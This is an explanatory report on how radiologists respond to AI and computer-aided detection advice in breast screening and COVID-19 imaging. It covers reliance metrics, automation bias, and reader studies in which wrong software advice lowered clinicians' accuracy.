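# AI advice to clinicians in breast cancer screening and COVID-19 pneumonia detection: how doctors use it and what happens when it is wrong

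## How AI advice reaches a clinician, and how reliance on it is measured

AI systems that analyse medical images mostly work as advisers. The software processes a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), a chest X-ray or a CT scan and displays a result. A clinician, usually a radiologist, looks at the same image and makes the diagnosis. Hospitals have tried this arrangement in breast cancer screening and in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia. Its success depends partly on how accurate the software is, and also on whether clinicians accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Testing the software alone cannot measure how clinicians respond to its advice.

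AI advice here means any AI output that a clinician sees while still making the decision. An unaided reading is the clinician's judgement of an image without that output. Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a reader or test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who are correctly identified, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who are correctly cleared. Readers can usually increase one by accepting a decrease in the other. For example, a radiologist who calls back more women finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy people.

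### Reading a screening mammogram

Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, so almost every image is normal and readers are looking for the few that are not. In Europe two readers normally examine each mammogram, while in the United States one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. *Breast screening*, the English guidance on image reading, makes double reading mandatory. When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether the woman returns to routine screening or goes to an assessment clinic. Some services also use this arbitration when both readers see an abnormality, to lower a high recall rate.

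Recall means calling a screened woman back for further tests before any diagnosis is made. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes more imaging, usually mammography and ultrasound, followed by a clinical examination and, if the findings call for it, a needle biopsy.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined results for 99,013 women. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's verdicts, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Together they found about seven cancers per 1,000 women screened, and four in five recalls were false alarms.

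Radiologists in many countries use a standard scale, BI-RADS, to report how strongly they suspect breast cancer. Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more imaging before judging, 1 is negative, 2 is benign, 3 is probably benign, 4 is suspicious, 5 is highly suggestive of cancer, and 6 is cancer already proved by biopsy. AI software can also give its advice as a BI-RADS category, the same form of assessment that the radiologist has to enter.

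Nobody knows on the day of the screen that a cancer has been missed. Doctors may later diagnose it as an interval cancer, meaning one found after a negative screen and before the next is due, which in England can be up to three years later. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram but the readers overlooked them, while others had not yet appeared. If AI advice leads a radiologist to dismiss a real tumour, an interval cancer diagnosis is one of the few ways the mistake will be discovered.

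Readers also influence one another without any software. English services can hide the first reader's decision from the second, but the guidance does not require it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the decision copied some of the first reader's recalls, so those women went to assessment without arbitration.

### Chest imaging for suspected COVID-19

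The standard test for COVID-19, PCR, detects the virus's genetic material in a sample from the patient. It needed specialist equipment and took at least 24 hours, according to Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It also missed infections. *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2020) puts its sensitivity between 71% and 98% and notes that the result depends on when staff take the sample.

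Doctors also used chest imaging to diagnose COVID-19 when PCR testing was not enough. WHO's *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (2020) suggested diagnosing without imaging when PCR results arrived in time. For patients with symptoms, it suggested imaging when PCR was unavailable, when results were late, or when a first test was negative but the doctor still strongly suspected the disease. The evidence for this was low-certainty, and practice changed quickly. According to *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19*, China's National Health Commission made chest CT a diagnostic criterion in one edition of its treatment programme and removed it in the next.

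COVID-19 pneumonia was hard to identify on chest imaging because it looks like other pneumonias. Cochrane's 2022 update concluded that CT and ultrasound are better at ruling out COVID-19 than at telling it apart from other respiratory disease, but warned that about half of the studies it reviewed had a high or unclear risk of bias. Radiologists could express their uncertainty with CO-RADS, a five-step scale that grades how likely a chest CT is to show COVID-19, with 3 meaning equivocal.

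The two settings use AI advice differently. A screening reader checks healthy women's images for a rare disease, and English programmes allow two weeks to deliver the result. A doctor with a breathless patient in 2020 was dealing with a common disease and had to choose a ward for the patient that day.

### What the software shows, and when

The simplest form of advice is a mark on the image, which shows the clinician where to look but not how suspicious the spot is. A score rates how suspicious the whole image is but does not show where to look. A category, such as a BI-RADS or CO-RADS grade, gives a conclusion that the clinician can adopt as it stands. A percentage looks like a probability of disease, but it should be read as one only if disease occurs that often among images given that figure. Heatmaps are colour overlays. Some show where the software locates the disease, while others show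 which areas most influenced its output, and these areas may differ.

The timing of the advice matters at least as much as its form. In a concurrent design, clinicians see the advice before or while they look at the image. In a sequential design, they commit to an opinion first, then see the advice and may revise. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, point out that checking someone else's suggestion differs from gathering findings and working out a diagnosis independently. A sequential design ensures that clinicians first assess the image independently, but it takes longer, and a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be slow to give it up.

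Software can also sort the images before anyone reads them, sending those with low scores to one reader and those with high scores to two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and as a way to reduce workload, in programmes that check it locally first. When software sorts the images, a wrong score can do harm even if the reader ignores it, because an image that shows a tumour but gets a low score has only one reader.

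### Automation bias, anchoring and the two kinds of failure

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own checking of the evidence. The concept comes from aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that calls the bias a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes the two kinds of error it produces in clinical terms. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came. In mammography, a clinician makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the software flagged her (false-positive advice), and an error of omission by missing a cancer because the software flagged nothing (false-negative advice). *Artificial intelligence,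 bias and clinical safety* reports that the bias may be strongest when the machine's output is "normal", as it nearly always is in screening.

Anchoring is broader: a pull towards any value or opinion that a person has already seen. The source can be software or a colleague, and it can also be the clinician's own first impression, in which case anchoring works against the advice. For answers on a numerical scale, psychologists measure the pull with the weight of advice, which Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, define as

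weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

A doctor who first puts the chance of COVID-19 at 20%, sees a software estimate of 80% and moves to 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5, having moved half the way to the software's estimate. Weight of advice does not show whether the change was a good idea.

Over-reliance on AI advice means making a wrong decision because the advice was wrong and the clinician followed it, while under-reliance means making a wrong decision although right advice was available. Both terms describe outcomes. Automation bias and anchoring are explanations for these outcomes, but they do not always apply. For example, a careful radiologist can follow wrong advice on an ambiguous image after checking everything there was to check.

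### Two rates, and 100 images

Each failure has a rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- Over-reliance rate: of the cases where the unaided reading was right and the advice wrong, the share that end wrong.
- Under-reliance rate: of the cases where the unaided reading was wrong and the advice right, the share that stay wrong.

Computer scientists often subtract the over-reliance and under-reliance rates from 1 and report the results. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls these relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, respectively. Both measures exclude cases where the reader and the software agree from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from agreement.

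Suppose, as an invented example, that a radiologist reads 100 images, records an answer for each, then sees the advice and answers again.

| Unaided reading | AI advice | Images | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 82 | 18 |

The radiologist changed four of the ten readings that were initially right to wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and left nine of the fifteen that needed correcting wrong, an under-reliance rate of 60%. With six correct readings gained and four lost, accuracy rose from 80 to 82. A study that published only those two totals would correctly describe the tool as modestly helpful, but would omit the four images on which it led the radiologist to abandon a correct reading.

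In the table, the radiologist switched on 40% of the disagreements where the software was wrong (4 of 10) and 40% of those where it was right (6 of 15), and so showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. The radiologist's score rose only because the software was right more often when the two disagreed. The software alone would have scored 85, and a reader who switched only when the advice was right would have scored 95.

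Real people seem to be slightly better than this at telling right advice from wrong, but less willing to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When right advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it in only 34% of cases, an under-reliance rate of 66%. They rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases, an over-reliance rate of 20%. None of the datasets concerned mammograms or chest images.

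In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging each choice by whether the advice turned out to be right, since the person choosing cannot know that at the time. They define reliance as the probability of going with the AI when it disagrees with the human, and compare it with what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. The radiologist in the example followed the software in 10 of 25 disagreements, or 40%. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad should have followed it every time, so by this standard the radiologist's only error was relying on it too little, even though following it turned four correct readings into wrong ones. The objection is fair if the question is whether the clinician behaved sensibly, but the simple rates are closer to what matters for a patient whose correct reading became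 a wrong one.

Even these measures count all errors equally. If the four losses were missed cancers and the six gains were unnecessary recalls avoided, few people would want the tool. The measures also require a known true diagnosis. Biopsy and follow-up provide one reasonably well for breast cancer, but COVID-19 researchers often had to rely on PCR, the imperfect test that imaging was meant to supplement.

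### Why the unaided reading matters

When clinicians see the advice from the start, the first column of the table cannot be filled in. The radiologist ends up wrong on 9 of the 15 images with wrong advice, which looks like 60% over-reliance, but would have erred on five of those without the advice. The radiologist also ends up wrong on 9 of the 85 images with right advice, which looks like only 11% under-reliance because the 85 include 70 images the radiologist would have read correctly alone. With the first column, the same behaviour was measured as 40% over-reliance and 60% under-reliance, so leaving it out makes over-reliance wrongly appear to be the worse problem.

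In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance from only the final decision and the advice, although 20 of the 22 used a sequential design in at least part of the work. Other common measures, such as how often people agree with the software or switch to its answer, are similarly limited because they do not show whether people should have done so.

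Comparing people who receive advice with a control group that reads without it measures the average effect of bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used a control group and found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. But changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out in the average, and the comparison cannot show which correct judgements the advice overturned.

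### What reader studies leave open

Most of the detailed evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians read a fixed set of past images whose true diagnosis the researchers know. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist would need to read about 14,000 ordinary screening mammograms to see 100 cancers. Researchers therefore enrich the set, meaning they include a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening would, and those studying bad advice deliberately add errors to the AI's advice. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* lists enriched image sets among the main weaknesses of the evidence on AI in screening.

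An example, again with invented figures, shows the size of the distortion. Suppose radiologists over-rely on false-negative advice 40% of the time, both in a test and in a screening programme. If the test set of 100 images includes 20 cancers that the radiologist would catch alone and the software wrongly clears, the radiologist misses 8. In the screening programme, 10,000 women include about 70 cancers that readers would catch alone. If the software wrongly clears 7 of them, its advice makes readers miss about 3. The number of people harmed depends on how often the software errs on real patients, whereas the experimenter chose how often it errs in the test set.

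The rate may also be different in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying figures from a mammogram experiment with planted errors directly to practice. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few images may grow suspicious of the software, while at a real workstation they might go weeks without noticing one. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's mistakes when it has generally been reliable and they are juggling tasks at the end of a shift. That would make the laboratory figures too low. But no patient is waiting for the result in a reader study, and doctors may check more carefully when the consequences are real.

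## Computer-aided detection: the first software prompts in mammography

Software was advising radiologists on mammograms long before deep learning. In computer-aided detection (CAD), software marks places on a mammogram that might show cancer, and the radiologist decides what they are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record.

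When it announced the approval, the FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists missed about 20 cancers for every 80 that routine screening detected. About half of the missed cancers had features that radiologists had overlooked, and the other half had features that looked benign. In the manufacturer's studies, CAD raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88.

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

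### How the software placed its marks

Engineers wrote down what a suspicious spot looks like and programmed the software to search for it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival product, Second Look, describes the steps. To find microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, the software enhanced small bright spots, separated them from the background by comparing local brightness, and checked their shape. It then grouped spots within 3 millimetres of one another and discarded any group of three or fewer. To find masses, it searched a coarser copy of the image for bright, roughly round areas and compared their size and shape with reference values. Finally, it compared all the candidates from one woman's images and kept those most likely to be malignant. The radiologist received a paper printout with rectangles around possible calcifications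 and ellipses around possible masses. ImageChecker also had a built-in neural network, according to SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, so these products were not entirely hand-designed.

Most of the marks were false. ImageChecker detected around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation but placed about two marks per case. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a study of films from two screening centres, 64% of cases had at least one mark. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

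Under the instructions, radiologists were to decide whether the woman needed further tests before looking at the printout, and then re-examine any places it marked. If there were no marks, they did not need to look again. Used this way, the software could raise suspicion but not lower it, and the FDA concluded that it would not increase the number of missed lesions.

The manufacturer's estimate of the benefit relied on the same assumption. Its researchers ran Second Look on 177 mammograms with cancers that radiologists had missed, and the software marked 62.7% of them. After allowing for marks that a radiologist might reasonably dismiss, they estimated that CAD would prevent at least 26.2% of misses. But no radiologist read those mammograms with the printout, so the study did not test whether radiologists search less carefully when they expect software to check their work.

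In a second study, ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms before and after seeing the marks, and recommended further tests for 657 women before and 677 after. Their first readings were, if anything, more cautious than usual, because they recommended tests for 16.6% of women, compared with 13.3% in earlier months. That counts against the idea that CAD made them careless, although recording every first opinion for a study may have made them more careful.

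### What readers did when the software missed a cancer

A British trial tested ImageChecker on 50 radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians. Each read films from the same 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without. On average, CAD changed neither their sensitivity nor their specificity.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how readers performed when the software missed a cancer. The trial included only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. It had 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20, either by marking only the wrong place or by marking nothing. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD, without being told that the software would perform much worse than before. They recalled only 52% of the cancers.

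These might simply have been difficult images. To check, the researchers gave the set to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

| Software's output on the cancer | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. The researchers judged from their answers that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

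The comparison is weakened because the two groups were different people and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Readers with CAD recalled fewer cancers even where the software had marked the right place (first row of the table), and they cleared slightly more of the healthy women (90% against 86%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with CAD may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain part of the 25-percentage-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points. Nobody read the images both with and without CAD, so the experiment cannot give an over-reliance rate.

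Some readers did not notice how often the software was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### How a missing mark became reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues suggested that readers had come to use CAD in a way its designers did not intend. With experience, readers learn that most marks are false and that an image with no marks is usually normal, so they start to treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is wrong.

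A hypothetical example shows why clinicians might reasonably learn to treat the absence of marks as reassuring. Suppose that 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that the software leaves no marks on the images of 10% of the women with cancer and 30% of the women without it. Before the software's output is considered, each woman's chance of cancer is 0.7%. A mark raises that chance only to 0.9%, while the absence of marks lowers it to 0.23%, so the absence is more informative than the marks the software was built to provide.

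The habit can cause a missed cancer in two ways. The reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the tumour, or may see something ambiguous and decide it is benign because the software did not mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a laboratory study from 2023, found some evidence for the second. In one experiment, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software's cue was wrong, but the same laboratory did not find this in all of its experiments.

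Radiologists may also find it hard to judge how much a negative result should reassure them. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from the software's output and its error rates. They considered the false-alarm rate when the output was positive but ignored it when the output was negative. The rate also matters for negative results, because when the software marks more healthy images, cancers make up a larger share of the images it leaves unmarked.

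Treating a missing mark as reassurance also has benefits. In the British trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's mammogram without CAD tended to move towards clearing her when they read it with CAD. Chance may explain some of this shift, since the same reader often gives different answers on different days, but it fits the idea that missing marks correctly reassured them.

### Helped and hindered by the same tool

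Reassurance is worth least on the cancers that are hardest to see. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the British trial to see whether its average result of no effect concealed gains and losses. They measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill, also without CAD, as

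skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 0 for someone who recalls healthy women as often as women with cancer, and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They then used regression models to estimate the chance that a reader of given skill would recall a cancer of given difficulty, with CAD and without it.

CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), which is less than one extra cancer detected per reader. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about two more cancers missed per reader. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the difficult ones.

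The loss among the best readers still needs confirmation. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs between skill groups after seeing the pattern in the same data, and only six readers were in the top group. People selected for an unusually good first score also tend to do worse the second time by chance alone. The researchers thought this effect was unlikely to have had much influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity.

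### CAD in American practice

In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites adopted CAD during that time. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, as NEJM Clinician reported, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase that could be due to chance, and the number of cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

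Radiologists at these seven sites recalled too many women, apparently because they followed false marks, whereas the readers studied by Alberdi and colleagues had recalled too few. This may be because the sites had only just started using CAD and their radiologists had not yet learned how often the marks were wrong.

A 2008 study led by Gromet found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. But Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) got poor results again when they repeated their work on a larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They analysed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states and found lower specificity with CAD and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer, as Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting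 more breast cancer, study shows*.

Those mammograms were on film. Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital examinations, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Only the detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early cancer confined to the milk ducts, was higher with CAD, at 1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9 without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software does not explain the results. CAD was costing American patients and insurers more than $400 million a year.

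Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). The absence of a CAD mark may have led them to overlook cancers. But they often worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, so differences between the sites may have contributed. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

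### Poor marks or misplaced reliance?

Poor marks alone may explain why CAD disappointed, but radiologists who dismiss thousands of false marks may also start to dismiss the correct ones, which is under-reliance. The British trial gives this some support. The software correctly marked 9 of the 20 cancers that screening had originally missed, yet readers' average sensitivity did not improve when they saw the marks. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study of digital mammograms, which concluded that the marks had not influenced radiologists overall.

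But if readers had ignored all the marks, CAD would not have increased recalls at the seven sites that adopted it, or made readers miss more of the unmarked cancers than colleagues who had no software. The clearest test is to keep the software's cues the same and change only how people use them, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) did. Participants who searched the image before seeing the cues missed fewer cancers than participants who saw both together, with no increase in false alarms. However, they ignored good advice more often, missing 11% of correctly cued cancers against 6%. Both groups had the same software, so the quality of its cues cannot explain the differences between them.

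The studies of American practice cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they compared readings with and without CAD and did not examine how radiologists responded to individual marks. The British trial only partly settles the question. Povyakalo and colleagues analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately and found no significant effect in either group, so they could not tie the best readers' losses to wrong output. Both explanations are probably true, and they are connected, because the many false marks gave readers good reason to pay more attention to the absence of a mark.

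### What has changed since

A deep-learning system learns from large numbers of example images which features indicate cancer, so engineers no longer have to specify them. It can also assess the image as a whole. In the experiment described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), for instance, radiologists saw a BI-RADS category and a heatmap. With CAD, readers had to infer from the absence of marks that an image was normal, whereas a BI-RADS category of 1 or 2 indicates this directly. The old argument that software can only add suspicion therefore no longer applies.

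The basic problem is still that the software misses some cancers and the radiologist cannot tell which. Greater accuracy may make those misses harder to catch. If the software in the invented example still left 10% of cancers unmarked but now marked only 10% of healthy women's images, a mark would raise the chance of cancer to 6%, and a missing mark would lower it to 0.08%. Radiologists would have more reason to trust an unmarked image, but seven women in 10,000 would still have a cancer that the software had not marked.

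## Radiologists given wrong AI advice on mammograms

Two more recent experiments tested what radiologists do when AI gives them wrong advice. Researchers in Cologne simulated an AI system and planted errors in its advice, while researchers in Nottingham used a commercial product and its actual mistakes.

### Planted errors in Cologne

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of an AI system. The radiologists believed it was a new product, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. For each mammogram, the system displayed a suggested category and a heatmap, which the radiologists could turn off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

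| Group | Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group name "moderately experienced" is a little misleading. Those radiologists had 5.4 years of experience on average, but only 13 months of it with mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). So 22 of the 27 readers were fairly new to reading mammograms, and they had the worst results. The five very experienced readers did better but still got only five or six of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms right.

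Inexperienced readers were especially easy to mislead when the suggested category was too high, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women. On the researchers' measure of how strongly these suggestions influenced readers, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2.

Dratsch and colleagues suggest that inexperienced readers were more vulnerable to wrong advice because they had little confidence in their own judgement. These readers gave the system's accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own BI-RADS ratings a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. But someone with five months' practice has good reason to doubt their own judgement, and these readers had just seen the system get ten mammograms in a row right.

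Readers also sped up during the session, according to RSNA. They may have been checking the AI's suggestions less carefully or getting used to the software.

Each group also under-relied on the AI, choosing a different category about a fifth of the time when it suggested the correct one. Some of these errors, and some of those made with wrong advice, would not affect the woman's care, because categories 1 and 2 both mean that the radiologist found nothing suspicious. The percentages therefore do not translate directly into missed cancers or unnecessary recalls.

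Choosing the correct BI-RADS category does not guarantee the right decision either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, tested how wrong AI risk estimates affected radiologists in training. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate.

### What the fall in accuracy can prove

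Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the Cologne radiologists never read the mammograms without the system. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is therefore the difference between their results with correct advice and with wrong advice. The study did not measure how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

This allows very different interpretations. The table below shows what the inexperienced readers' results would imply under three assumptions about how accurate they were without advice. The figures also depend on three other assumptions: the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were no harder than the other 28, right advice never caused an incorrect reading, and wrong advice never caused a correct one.

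| Assumed accuracy alone | Correct readings overturned by wrong advice | Wrong readings corrected by right advice | Net change over 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 71% | 13 more correct |
| 50% | 60% | 59% | 5 more correct |
| 70% | 72% | 32% | 3 fewer correct |

The published results fit both the possibility that these readers would have been right only 30% of the time alone, in which case the system's advice mostly led them to the correct answer, and the possibility that they would have been right 70% of the time, in which case it mostly misled them. Under the same assumptions, the over-reliance rate for the very experienced readers was at most 45% and could be much lower.

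The experiment provides good evidence that the advice changed what radiologists wrote down. Harder images are probably not enough to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. Radiologists were also more likely to enter an incorrect category when the system had suggested that category, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Image difficulty alone would not explain that pattern.

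*Augmentation or erosion?* says the study has strong internal validity because it compares each reader's results with right and wrong advice. That is fair when judging whether readers do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. But the experiment cannot show whether radiologists do better with the software than without it, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

It is also unclear whether the readers relied on the system too much. Copying every suggestion in the set of 40 would have produced 28 correct answers, or 70%. If the published percentages apply to that set, inexperienced readers got about 62% right, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. The first two groups would then have done better by copying the system every time. The readers often rejected its advice and were not very good at choosing when to do so. This is different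 from the problem Dratsch and colleagues worry about, which is that radiologists who trust AI will start "mindlessly following" it.

A related experiment by several of the same researchers produced similar figures. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect, according to VU Amsterdam's *AI better to be good!* (2023). A later experiment in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, also included deliberate AI errors, but it did have radiologists read without AI as well.

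### Real errors in Nottingham

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also included an unaided reading. The pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham and published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience.

Each radiologist read the same 60 mammograms twice while cameras tracked their eyes, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool made by Lunit. The tool gives each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100 and marks those that score 10 or more. The researchers established the true diagnoses from pathology or three years of follow-up.

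Forty of the women had cancer. The tool marked the cancer in 26 of them and missed it in 14. It also put false marks on the images of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

| What the tool did | Mammograms | Median result unaided | Median result with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the cancer | 14 | 71% sensitivity | 39% sensitivity |
| Falsely marked a healthy woman's image | 14 | 21% specificity | 39% specificity |

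The median reader caught ten of the 14 cancers that the tool missed when reading alone, but only five or six when using it. An experienced person could usually see these cancers, and a screening programme needs its human readers to find them when the software fails. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar drop for cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD) left unmarked, but here the same people read the images with and without the software.

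The readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had been catching, which suggests an over-reliance rate of about 45%. This estimate is rough because it comes from medians and because a reader's answers vary somewhat between two readings of the same image.

Readers became less likely to recall healthy women whose images the tool had falsely marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a normal mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the mammogram without the tool, and two did when they used it.

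Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists' scepticism towards false marks is reasonably well calibrated. That seems too generous. Readers improved from a very poor starting point, but a specificity of 39% means they still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women.

### What the eye tracking adds

The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. On the falsely marked images, the average fixation was slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes this second result to the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract says that it concerns the false marks.)

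Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the tool failed to highlight the tumour, and that they checked false marks more superficially. They found no change in fixations when the tool was right. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, goes further and writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism" behind the missed cancers.

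These differences alone look too small to make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Over a 25-second reading, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation. Fixation length changed by only 0.02 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant, so chance is not the most likely explanation for them.

A fixation rate also does not show whether radiologists overlooked the tumour or saw it and dismissed it. Telling them to search the whole image would help only if they had overlooked the tumour.

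An earlier eye-tracking study suggests that AI might change where radiologists look without reducing how long they look. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI tool, and took about 30 seconds per case either way (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). With the tool, they spent more of that time on the places it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps if the cancer is in a flagged place, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention.

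In the Nottingham study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The marks may not account for all of the increase, because images with many marks are probably more complicated to begin with.

### Why false marks and missing marks had different effects

A false mark is easier to check than a missing one because it shows the reader where to look. An experienced reader can examine that spot, recognise normal tissue and move on. When the tool leaves a tumour unmarked, the reader has to find it without help and may have less reason to look hard.

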